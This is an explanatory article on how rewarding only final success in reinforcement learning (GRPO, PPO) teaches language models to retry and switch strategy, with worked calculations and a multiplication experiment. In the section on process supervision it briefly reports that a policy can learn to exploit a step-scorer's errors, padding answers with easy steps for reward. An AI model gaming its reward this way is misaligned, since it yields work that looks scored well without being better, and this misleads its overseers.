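# How rewarding only final success trains language models to retry and switch strategy

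## How a language model is trained on final results alone

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply it after two stages of imitation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce chosen example answers. A well-known weakness of imitation is that good examples rarely show how to recover from mistakes. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how, around 2009, the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a neural network to copy recordings of his own driving in a racing game. Because Ross drove well, the recordings held few examples of steering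 back towards the middle of the road, so once the network drifted a little, it tended to drift further. In reinforcement learning, a model acts from situations that its own mistakes have produced, so the training data include what happens after a mistake.

For mathematics and programming, the score usually depends on the final result, because a program can check whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. In *SPROUT*, a study of coding agents on long tasks, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the de facto way of training such agents.

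### One rollout and its score

A coding agent is a language model with tools for opening files, editing them and running commands. Suppose one receives a report that a program crashes on 29 February. It reads the code that parses dates, changes a line and runs the tests, but two fail. The agent reads the error message and writes that the fault may be in the function that calls the parser. It undoes its edit, changes that function instead and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent submits its work.

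Everything from the prompt to the submission is one rollout. The second fix is a retry, a further attempt after a failed one. It is also a strategy switch because it takes a different approach. Commercial agents work in this loop. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code that, among other things, "iteratively runs tests until passing results are achieved".

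An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of a rollout, based only on the final result. The model card *DeepSWE Preview* describes a simple outcome reward for a coding agent, which is 1 if the final patch passes a selected sample of tests within five minutes and 0 if it fails any of them or runs out of time. Under this rule, the leap-day rollout earns 1, as does a rollout that finds the right edit at once. A rollout earns 0 if it submits the first edit despite the two failing tests, or if it makes ten more attempts and never finds the fault. The rule does not directly score the number of attempts, reading the error message or changing approach.

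### From the score to a change in the model

In training, the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. That text includes the prompt, the model's earlier tokens and any tool output. The model writes by drawing tokens from these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different rollouts, some with a retry and some without.

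Training then shifts the probabilities. The usual recipe is the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write in essentially this form:

g = average over all sampled tokens of [ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the text before it, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that token. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's parameters to raise the log of that probability. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than a baseline expectation. The update raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage, lowers it if the advantage is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the advantage is zero.

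The formula covers only tokens that the model produced, so if the model never writes a second attempt after a failed test, a reward for passing cannot make second attempts more likely. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position also add up to one. If training raises the probability of the token that begins another edit after a failed test, it must therefore lower the combined probability of the alternatives, which include the token that begins a submission.

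Each update is also small by design. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, divides a token's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Habits learned in training therefore build up over many updates.

### GRPO: a baseline from other attempts at the same task

The formula leaves open where the advantage comes from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from a comparison. The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's reward is set against the group:

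Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Models commonly make eight attempts at each task. According to Together AI, each step of the DeepSWE agent's final training run used 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 512 software containers ran in parallel.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the leap-day bug and three pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each success gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Some implementations divide by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72, but this choice doesn't affect anything below.

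Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's number. If the rollout with the two fixes is one of the three successes, the tokens where the model tries the failed first fix, reads the error message, undoes the edit and makes the second fix all get +1.29.

The same reward of 1 is worth more when success is rare:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
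| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When only one of G rollouts in a group succeeds, it receives an advantage of √(G − 1), the largest a success can get (*sGPO*, 2026).

### Groups without signal

The first and last rows of the table contain only zeros because, when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the group mean and the outcome reward changes no parameters. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these groups "failed" and "solved". It calls the mixed groups, the only ones from which GRPO can learn, "contrastive".

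Groups without signal, in which the attempts all fail or all succeed, are very common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any training. All eight attempts had the same result on 51.4% of the problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same result with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this probability is less than 1% if the policy solves the problem half the time, and about two thirds if it solves the problem once in twenty attempts.

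The problem does not fade as the model improves. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that rewards did not vary at 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. This is likely because the model solves a growing number of problems on every attempt, a trend that *DAPO* (2025) reports for its own training. To address this, *DAPO* samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. This fills each batch with useful groups, but the model still learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails.

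The hardest tasks give a model the most occasions to retry, but they are also the most likely to yield no update, because every rollout in a group may fail. If one rollout recovers from its mistake and passes while the rest fail, the group does yield an update, and every token of the passing rollout receives an advantage of +2.65.

### PPO: a baseline from a forecast

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the critic. At each point in a rollout the critic predicts the final reward to be expected from there, written V(sₜ). The standard way to turn these forecasts into advantages comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

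δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The prediction error at a single step, δₜ, is the reward at that step plus the critic's next forecast, minus its previous one. When only the final outcome is rewarded, the reward rₜ is zero at every step except the last. The advantage is the sum of the prediction errors from the current step onwards, with less weight given to more distant ones.

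The discount γ (gamma) sets how much a reward shrinks with each token between a decision and the reward. At γ = 1, a passing test counts in full for every token in the rollout. At γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand tokens away keeps about 0.004% of its value, so an early decision to keep trying after a failure would get almost no credit for the success it made possible.

The second parameter, λ (lambda), sets how much the calculation relies on the critic. When λ is near 0, an action's advantage is little more than the change in the forecast from one step to the next. When λ is near 1, the advantage approaches the actual result minus the forecast, and with both parameters at 1 it is exactly Aₜ = R − V(sₜ), where R is the final reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point. At that value, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, about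 0.6%, in the advantage of an action a hundred tokens before the end, and the rest of the signal has to come through the critic's forecasts.

PPO can therefore assign different advantages to two parts of the same rollout, which GRPO in its basic form cannot. When the leap-day tests fail, a good critic lowers its forecast. If λ is low, the first edit can then receive a negative advantage even though the rollout ends in success. If λ is 1, the edit still receives a positive advantage, because the tests eventually pass and the forecast before the edit was below 1. In either case, the update uses the forecast made after the failure as the baseline for a retry.

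All this depends on a critic that forecasts well. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for not using one. The critic is typically another network about the same size as the policy, so it requires more memory and computation. It is also hard to train the critic to forecast accurately at every token when the score arrives only at the last one.

### One number for thousands of decisions

The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It is especially hard when rollouts are long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged around 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and the training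 algorithm has to spread it over all of those tokens.

GRPO spreads credit or blame for the final result evenly across an answer's steps, and Yu and colleagues tried to measure how often this rewards a wrong step or penalizes a right one. They took a model's answers to 500 MATH problems, had another language model divide them into steps, and asked it to judge each step without seeing the final outcome. It judged that 6.6% of the steps in correct answers were wrong but counted as good, and that 51.5% of the steps in incorrect answers were right but counted as bad. These figures depend on the judging model, and the second probably overstates the harm, because a step can be right in itself and still lead to a dead end. When a correct answer contains a wrong step, either the error did not matter or something later made up for it.

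The same problem affects recovery attempts. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that spreading credit evenly across a rollout can reward a useless self-criticism because the rollout happened to succeed, or penalise a useful correction because something else went wrong afterwards. They also describe coding agents that see a test fail and diagnose the failure plausibly but then continue in the same wrong direction, so text that reads like a strategy switch may not be followed by one.

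Spreading credit evenly works because choices recur across rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts are equally long and begin with the same command to list the files. That command receives +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, for a total of zero. A choice that appears more often in successes than in failures ends up with a positive total. Over many groups, the credit for irrelevant tokens tends to cancel out and the credit for useful ones accumulates, even though the algorithm never identifies which decision mattered. This method is noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the rollout because, as Schulman and colleagues observed in 2015, the effect of one action mixes with the effects of all the others.

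The main alternative is process supervision, which attaches labels, rewards or penalties to the intermediate steps. These often come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to score single steps. In *DeepSeekMath*, each reasoning step gets a score, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Such a scheme could mark the first leap-day edit as a mistake while still rewarding the second, though step-reward schemes differ considerably in how they treat an error and its repair. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks of process supervision as expensive labels, unreliable scores and the risk that the policy learns to exploit the scorer's errors. In its experiments, when the penalty for wrong steps was too large, answers grew longer and final accuracy fell, because the model had learned that long chains of easy,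 correct steps earned high rewards.

With an outcome reward alone, the failed first edit and the decision to look elsewhere both received +1.29 because of a later test result. In another rollout, the model may have made the same decision and found nothing, and that decision received −0.77. The reward has no term for retrying, so why should training on it make a model more likely to try again?

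## A worked example: what the update does after a failed attempt

Training on final results can favour retrying because the alternative, stopping after a visible failure, earns nothing. Any option that sometimes leads to a pass is therefore better than stopping. A small calculation shows how strong this effect is and when it reverses. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a trained model.

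### Stopping, repeating and switching

Suppose a model passes a task on its first attempt with probability p = 0.3. When it fails, it can see the failure, as a coding agent can when tests fail. It then does one of three things:

- It stops, with probability 0.6, and scores 0.
- It repeats the same approach, with probability 0.3, and this works 10% of the time.
- It switches to another approach, with probability 0.1, and this works 40% of the time.

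The success chances of 0.1 and 0.4 are the recovery rates, written r. A recovery rate can include any further retries that follow, so the example is less narrow than it looks. From the point just after a failure, the chance of ending in success is

V = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.07

and the overall chance of success is p + (1 − p)V = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.349.

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Raising the logit of option k by a small amount therefore raises that option's probability πₖ and lowers the others in proportion to their size. Working this through the formula for overall success gives the slope with respect to each logit:

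slope for option k = (1 − p) · πₖ · (rₖ − V)

The policy gradient moves each logit in the direction of its slope. The slope is positive if the option's recovery rate is above V, the average over everything the model does after a failure, and negative if it is below. The other two factors, 1 − p and πₖ, scale its size. If first attempts nearly always pass, 1 − p is small and the model learns little about retrying from the task. If the model almost never takes an option, πₖ is small and its logit rises little, even if its recovery rate is high. With a switching probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the slope for switching would be about ninety times smaller.

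The table gives the slopes at the start and at a later stage, when the model stops with probability 0.3, repeats with probability 0.3 and switches with probability 0.4.

| After a failure | Recovery rate | Probability at the start | Slope at the start | Probability later | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.6 | −0.0294 | 0.3 | −0.0399 |
| Repeat | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.0063 | 0.3 | −0.0189 |
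| Switch | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.0231 | 0.4 | +0.0588 |

At the start, V, the average chance of success, is only 0.07. Repeating a failed approach works 10% of the time, which is above that average, so training raises the logits for repeating and switching and lowers the logit for stopping. At the later stage, V has risen to 0.19. Repeating still works 10% of the time, but that is now below average, so training lowers its logit too.

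The update therefore reduces the probability of stopping first and the probability of merely repeating later, sometimes much later. If the three logits follow these slopes in small steps from the starting values, with everything else fixed, the probability of repeating rises from 30% to about 38% before it falls. A model partway through training may thus repeat failed approaches more often than it did before training, even though the same reward will later make this less likely.

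The calculation includes no bonus for switching strategy. If repeating worked 40% of the time and switching 10%, as might happen when failures come from careless slips rather than wrong ideas, training would favour repeating. If neither ever worked, V and all three slopes would be zero.

### Why retries look like a mark of failure

The same example seems to give the opposite answer when one looks at whole rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the expected counts are:

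| Course of the rollout | Rollouts | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt passes | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Fails, then stops | 420 | 0 | 420 |
| Fails, then repeats | 210 | 21 | 189 |
| Fails, then switches | 70 | 28 | 42 |

Of the 280 rollouts with a retry, 49 (17.5%) pass, compared with 300 (41.7%) of the 720 without one. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so retries would seem to get a negative advantage most of the time.

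Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive a formula for this kind of comparison, which they use to explain an experiment on rewriting strings of symbols. Take any feature that a rollout either has or lacks, such as containing a retry. In a group of G rollouts, let n succeed, and let k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures have the feature. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G − n)). Adding up the advantages of all rollouts with the feature gives

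√(n(G − n)) · ( k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) )

The factor in front is positive, so the sign depends on the group contrast in brackets, which is the share of successes that contain the feature minus the share of failures that do. If three of eight rollouts succeed, and one success and three failures contain a retry, the contrast is 1/3 − 3/5, or about −0.27, and the advantages of those four rollouts sum to −1.03. In the 1,000 rollouts above, the contrast for retrying is 49/349 − 231/651, or about −0.21.

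This negative number mostly reflects when retries happen. The model retries only after a failure, when its chance of passing is already low, while the rollouts without a retry include all 300 that passed on the first attempt. On a harder task, with p below about 11% and everything else the same, rollouts with a retry would pass more often than those without, so the number would be positive. The slopes at the decision would keep their signs.

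Because the option probabilities come from a softmax, the update's effect on the decision depends on how each option compares with the others available at that point. When the model chooses an option and that rollout has advantage A, the update, before multiplying by the step size, adds A to the chosen option's logit and then subtracts πₖ · A from every option's logit, including the chosen one. The table sums these changes over the 700 rollouts that reached the decision, with the overall success rate of 0.349 as the baseline and without dividing by the standard deviation.

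| Option | Total advantage when chosen | Option's share of the −195.3 total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −146.58 | −117.18 | −29.40 |
| Repeat | −52.29 | −58.59 | +6.30 |
| Switch | +3.57 | −19.53 | +23.10 |

Dividing the last column by 1,000 gives the slopes from the start of the example. The total for repeating is −52.29, but its logit still rises because the model's other choices at that point did worse on average.

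The baseline makes no difference to the result. With a baseline of 0, repeating collects 21, and its share of the 49 successes is 14.7, which again leaves 6.3. According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a baseline cancels on average whenever, given the text so far, it does not depend on the token the model is about to choose. GRPO's group mean breaks this condition slightly because it includes the rollout's own reward. This is harmless because it only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 7/8 in a group of eight. This result does not cover the separate step of dividing by the standard deviation.

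### Small groups and shared parameters

The cancellation holds on average over many rollouts, but the update from a single group can go in the wrong direction. With the starting probabilities, 56% of groups of eight contain no switch, and only about 20% contain a successful one.

Suppose three rollouts pass on the first attempt, three fail and stop, and two fail, repeat and fail again. Each of the five failures has an advantage of −0.77. By the same subtraction as in the table, the logit for stopping does not change, the one for repeating falls by 0.39, and the one for switching rises by 0.39, although no rollout switched. If one of the two repeats had been a failed switch instead, the logit for repeating would have risen by 0.39 and the one for switching would have fallen by the same amount. Groups with a failed switch are common because 60% of switches fail. The better recovery rate of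 switching shows only over many groups.

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, describes the underlying difference, which is that the exact advantage averages to zero over the options at each decision, but sampled results measured against a batch average do not. A wrong early commitment can then become a trap, making rewarded rollouts so rare that a batch contains nothing to pull the policy back. In the example, a model that switches after only 0.5% of its failures would produce a successful switch in about one in ninety groups of eight. It is unclear how often the trap occurs in practice. Siboni studied it in a tiny setting where he could enumerate every possible sequence, and it did not appear in his test with a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model.

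The example also treats all failures as one situation. In text generation, as Siboni points out, the state is the exact text so far, so two rollouts that fail in different words are in different states. Experience with one failure helps with another only because the network uses the same parameters for both. With shared parameters, the baseline still cancels on average, but the update mixes the effects of different situations. If the tendency to retry after a failure also makes the model redo correct work, the update combines the benefit after failures with the harm after correct work.

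A more direct way to compare options is to sample several continuations from the same point. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had a model identify the first wrong step in one of its failed solutions, return to the text just before that step and write several new continuations. That part of the update applied only to the new text. On a set of coding problems, the model learned two to three times faster than with GRPO. But because the new continuations begin before the error, they mainly teach the model to avoid it rather than to recover from it. Continuations from error-free text reached the right answer nearly twice as often as those from text containing an error, which suggests that leaving an error in the text makes recovery harder.

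In real training, too, retries are more common in rollouts that end in a wrong answer. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports this pattern in four models that used tools to solve mathematics problems. In the same study, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a multi-turn version of GRPO rose, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The total advantage on tool-call tokens was negative in most batches, and averaging the loss over length made it more negative.

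The study attributes the decline to this negative total, including the part that falls on attempts to recover. The worked example is a reason for caution about that explanation, because repeating had a clearly negative total there and still gained probability. The model also kept calling tools about as often as before, but a smaller share of the calls ran without error. One possible explanation is that lowering the probability of the tokens in a valid call raises the probability of tokens that no rollout tried, and most replacements for a token in working code are mistakes.

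When the tool-call tokens for a task have a negative average advantage, the study's remedy adds just enough advantage to all of them to bring the average up to zero. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this addition depends on what the model chooses, so it also acts as a small bonus for calling a tool. Together with two other changes, the remedy raised average accuracy by 3.61 percentage points on the 3-billion-parameter model. This result shows that the combination helped, but not how much of the decline came from penalizing retries.

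### When the failure is not visible

A coding agent can read a failed test, but a model solving a mathematics problem often gets no sign that its answer is wrong. If it tries again, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let b be the chance that a retry spoils a right answer, and let r be the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Retrying after every answer changes the success rate by

(1 − p) · r − p · b

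so retrying pays only if (1 − p)r is greater than p · b. Suppose r = 0.2 and b = 0.3. If p = 0.3, the change is 0.14 − 0.09 = +0.05. If p = 0.8, it is 0.04 − 0.24 = −0.20. The same habit helps a weak model and hurts a strong one, and the two effects balance at p = r/(r + b) = 0.4.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same calculation to repeated rounds of correction and shows that accuracy approaches this balance point. In the example, each round halves the distance to 0.4. A model that starts at 0.3 rises to 0.35 and then 0.375, while one that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.6 and then 0.5.

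A model can do better if it retries selectively. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and checks each answer before deciding whether to retry. The check flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, so out of 1,000 answers it flags 120 wrong ones and 40 right ones. If the model retries only the flagged answers, it fixes 24 and spoils 12, a net gain of 12. Retrying the other 840 would fix 16 and spoil 228. Rewarding only final success therefore encourages the model to retry flagged answers and discourages it from retrying the rest.

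Training on final results can select for checking along with retrying, even though the reward has no term for checking. A rollout with a useful check is more likely to end with the right answer, but the check helps only if its result affects whether the model stops or retries. Some rollouts must therefore include both checking and retrying before training can strengthen them together.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, describe self-correction as a cycle in which the model writes an answer and then decides whether to stop or write another. Let p be the chance that any one answer is right, s the chance of stopping after a right answer, and w the chance of trying again after a wrong one. If the model can continue for as long as it likes, its final accuracy is

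p · s / (1 − [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)w])

With p = 0.3, s = 0.95 and w = 0.5, this is about 0.45. If the model is equally likely to stop after right and wrong answers, so that w = 1 − s, the formula reduces to p. In this model, trying again doesn't help unless the language model has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also show that the reward part of the objective applies the same rollout advantage to the answer tokens and to the decision to stop or continue, so a final reward trains both.

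*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) measured how often models fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones when asked to revise without outside feedback. Revision improved the models' average results on every benchmark. On two difficult benchmarks, the stronger Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models. This fits the formula, because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. But the study compared ways of using existing models, so it doesn't show what training would reinforce.

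### Credit for the failed attempt

When a model fails, switches strategy and then passes, GRPO reinforces the failed attempt along with the successful one. This raises the worry that training teaches the model to fail first and succeed later.

The failed attempt does receive that credit in the single rollout, but training discourages failed first attempts on average. In the example, 700 first attempts fail, and only 49 of those rollouts go on to pass. With a baseline of 0.349, these 49 each receive an advantage of +0.651, and the other 651 each receive −0.349. The average advantage of a failed first attempt is therefore −0.279, compared with +0.651 for a first attempt that passes.

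Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, derive the general rule for a setting in which the model gets another attempt after each failure, up to a fixed number. The expected final reward after attempt i is

rᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) · Vᵢ

Here rᵢ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails (it is not the recovery rate), and Vᵢ is the chance that a later attempt succeeds. A pass is worth 1 and a failure is worth V, so the advantage of passing the first attempt is 1 − V.

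This difference shrinks as the model gets better at recovering. It is 0.93 at the start of the example. It would be 0.6 if the model always switched strategy, and 0.1 if retries worked 90% of the time. Training on the final result never rewards a first failure in itself, but it gives a model that recovers reliably little extra reward for being right the first time.

Some failures are also more useful than others. Suppose the model recovers 15% of the time after a failed attempt that produces a clear error message, but 1% of the time after one that gives no clue. Against the same baseline of 0.349, the average advantages of these attempts are −0.199 and −0.339, so training discourages both, but the informative one less. Part of the credit that failed attempts receive is therefore useful, because some of them make the next attempt easier.

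Giving every attempt in a rollout the same final result makes the update noisier. Ildiz and colleagues compare this with an ideal method that gives each attempt its exact expected value. Both methods produce the right update on average, but the whole-rollout method's update for each attempt varies more from sample to sample whenever later success is uncertain.

Several methods keep a later success from rewarding an earlier failure. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) lets a successful retry pass credit back only to the steps the earlier attempt took before it went wrong. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) scores each attempt separately, so a successful retry earns credit but the failures before it do not.

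Scoring attempts separately changes the training objective. Dao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, their method reduces the expected number of failures before a success. Under that objective, the benefit of passing on the first attempt is the number of further attempts it saves. That is at least one, even if the next attempt is certain to pass, so training always favors passing the first time. If the goal is to succeed eventually, as Ildiz and colleagues assume, scoring each attempt by its own result gives too much weight to early attempts and works like a discount on later ones.

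### One retry under GRPO and PPO

Suppose PPO's critic correctly predicts an expected final reward of 0.349 at the start, 0.07 after the first failure, and 0.4 once the model has decided to switch. The table shows the advantages for a rollout that fails, switches and passes, then for one that fails, switches and fails again. To keep the comparison simple, each part of a rollout counts as a single step, and GRPO's advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

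| Method | Failed first attempt | Decision to switch | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.651 or −0.349 | +0.651 or −0.349 | +0.651 or −0.349 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | +0.651 or −0.349 | +0.93 or −0.07 | +0.60 or −0.40 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | −0.279 in both cases | +0.33 in both cases | +0.60 or −0.40 |

At λ = 1, the advantage is the result minus the forecast. The forecast is low after a failed attempt, so the decision to switch receives +0.93 if the next attempt passes and only −0.07 if it fails. The failed first attempt gets the same credit as under GRPO.

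At λ = 0, the credit for each step depends only on how much the forecast changes. The failed attempt therefore receives −0.279 even when the rollout passes, and the decision to switch receives +0.33 even when the second attempt fails.

On average, all three methods favour switching over stopping by the same amount. Under GRPO, switching averages +0.051 and stopping −0.349, a difference of 0.40. Under PPO with a perfect critic, they average +0.33 and −0.07, also 0.40 apart, but PPO reaches this average difference with less noise.

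The choice of λ matters when the critic makes mistakes, as any real critic does. Suppose the model has rarely switched, and the critic predicts a success rate of 0.05 after a switch when the true rate is 0.4. At λ = 0, the decision to switch receives an advantage of 0.05 − 0.07 = −0.02, even in a rollout that passes. PPO would discourage the best option until the critic's predictions improved. At λ = 1, the same decision still receives +0.93 when the rollout passes. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that a poor critic at λ = 1 makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct, while λ below 1 gives the correct average only if the critic is perfect.

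Over a retry of several hundred tokens, the usual λ of 0.95 behaves much like λ = 0. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that PPO failed on tasks that need long reasoning when it used this setting and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. The models' outputs became much shorter early in training, which leaves less room for a second attempt. The paper's remedy, which *VAPO* (2025) builds on, keeps λ at 0.95 for the policy but trains the critic with λ = 1, so the critic learns from the actual final result however long the output is.

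Setting λ very slightly below 1 may work better than setting it to 1. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, at which 40% of the final result still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token answer. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards. Relying a little on the critic seems to have reduced the noise by more than it distorted the average.

Their Sudoku experiment shows how hard the critic's task can be. The model filled in one cell per turn, and an ordinary critic had to judge from a partly filled grid whether the puzzle was still solvable. Training with this critic went worse than with the simple group average. Training went better than with either of these methods when the critic could see the completed solution, which the model could not. A critic that judges whether a failed attempt is recoverable faces a similar problem.

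The choice of λ can also affect retries indirectly, through answer length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, with λ below 1, PPO favours shorter answers when rewards are positive and longer ones when they are negative. Because retries make answers longer, this preference could encourage or discourage retries whether or not they help.

### The price of a longer rollout

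So far, a late success has counted as much as an early one. Discounting later rewards or penalizing each token changes this and can reverse the ranking of the options.

With a discount of γ = 0.999 per token, a success 1,000 tokens later keeps about 37% of its value, so a switch that works 40% of the time is worth about 0.15 when the model decides to make it. That is still better than stopping after a visible failure, which is worth nothing. The discount also favours quick retries over slow ones. If repeating the old approach takes 500 tokens and working out a new one takes 3,000, repeating is worth 0.1 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.06, while switching is worth 0.4 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.02. The model would learn to repeat the old approach even though switching works four times as often.

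A penalty per token can make stopping the better choice. Suppose the penalty is 0.0002 per token and either kind of retry takes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 0.2. Repeating is then worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and switching 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. With the starting probabilities, V falls from 0.07 to −0.01, and the slopes become +0.0042 for stopping, −0.0189 for repeating and +0.0147 for switching. Training now makes stopping more likely, whereas without the penalty it made stopping less likely, and it makes repeating less likely from the beginning. Once the model switches often enough to bring V above zero, training makes stopping less likely again. If the penalty for a retry exceeds 0.4, neither kind is worth making, and training makes stopping more likely throughout.

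The number of tokens already used on the failed attempt doesn't affect this choice, because it is the same whatever the model does next. A penalty for each wrong step can affect the choice, because it may apply to the retry as well as to the original mistake.

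## Long multiplication: learning when to stop and when to try again

Multiplying a three-digit number by a nine-digit one takes dozens of small steps, and one mistake makes the product wrong. A language model working in text without a calculator can find the mistake only by checking its work. Zhao and colleagues used such problems to find out whether training on final results improves the answers a model writes or its decisions to keep an answer or try again.

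### The experiment

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways, using 20,000 problems that each multiplied a four-digit number by a five-digit number. One version imitated worked solutions that went straight to the answer. Another imitated solutions that could include several attempts, with errors pointed out and corrected. The third was trained with GRPO, generating eight solutions to each problem and receiving a reward only for those whose final product was exactly right.

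They then tested each model on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of three to nine digits, with 100 problems of each size and one rollout per problem. None of these sizes had appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 3×3 | 3×4 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT without reflection | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
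| SFT with reflection | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

On problems up to 3×5, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reflective solutions worked as well as reinforcement learning and far better than SFT on direct solutions. At 3×6, reinforcement learning scored 90% (95% confidence interval 84–96%), while reflective SFT scored 49% (39–59%). The intervals account only for chance variation in the test problems, so a second training run might give somewhat different figures.

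### Three probabilities

To explain the gap, Zhao and colleagues split the policy into a sampling part, which writes the answers, and a decision part, which either ends the rollout or starts another attempt. The split exists only in the analysis, since a single network predicts every token. Under this split, the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its answers and its decisions.

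As in the worked example, p is the chance that an attempt is right, s the chance of stopping after a right answer and w the chance of trying again after a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues estimated all three for each problem size, taking p from first attempts. The earlier formula for final accuracy can be rearranged as the share of stops that fall on a right answer:

accuracy = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

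Here p·s is the chance that the model stops on a right answer after any one attempt, and (1 − p)(1 − w) is the chance that it stops on a wrong one. Suppose first tries are right 20% of the time, and the model accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. Accuracy is then 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.40), or about 32%. If the model accepted every wrong answer, accuracy would be 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.80), or about 19%.

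Equivalently, the odds of ending with a right answer are the odds of a right first try multiplied by s/(1 − w). In the example, this factor is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so rejecting half of all wrong answers nearly doubles the odds of success, however hard the problem is.

For the model trained by reinforcement learning, p fell from about 80% on the easiest problems to below 20% on the hardest. Its decisions to accept or reject an answer worsened less. It accepted nearly all right answers, and it still rejected 40–60% of wrong ones on problem sizes far from those in training. The model trained on reflective texts also accepted right answers, but its rejection rate for wrong ones fell towards zero on the harder sizes, so it mostly kept its first answer whether or not it was right.

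### How much of the gap comes from retrying

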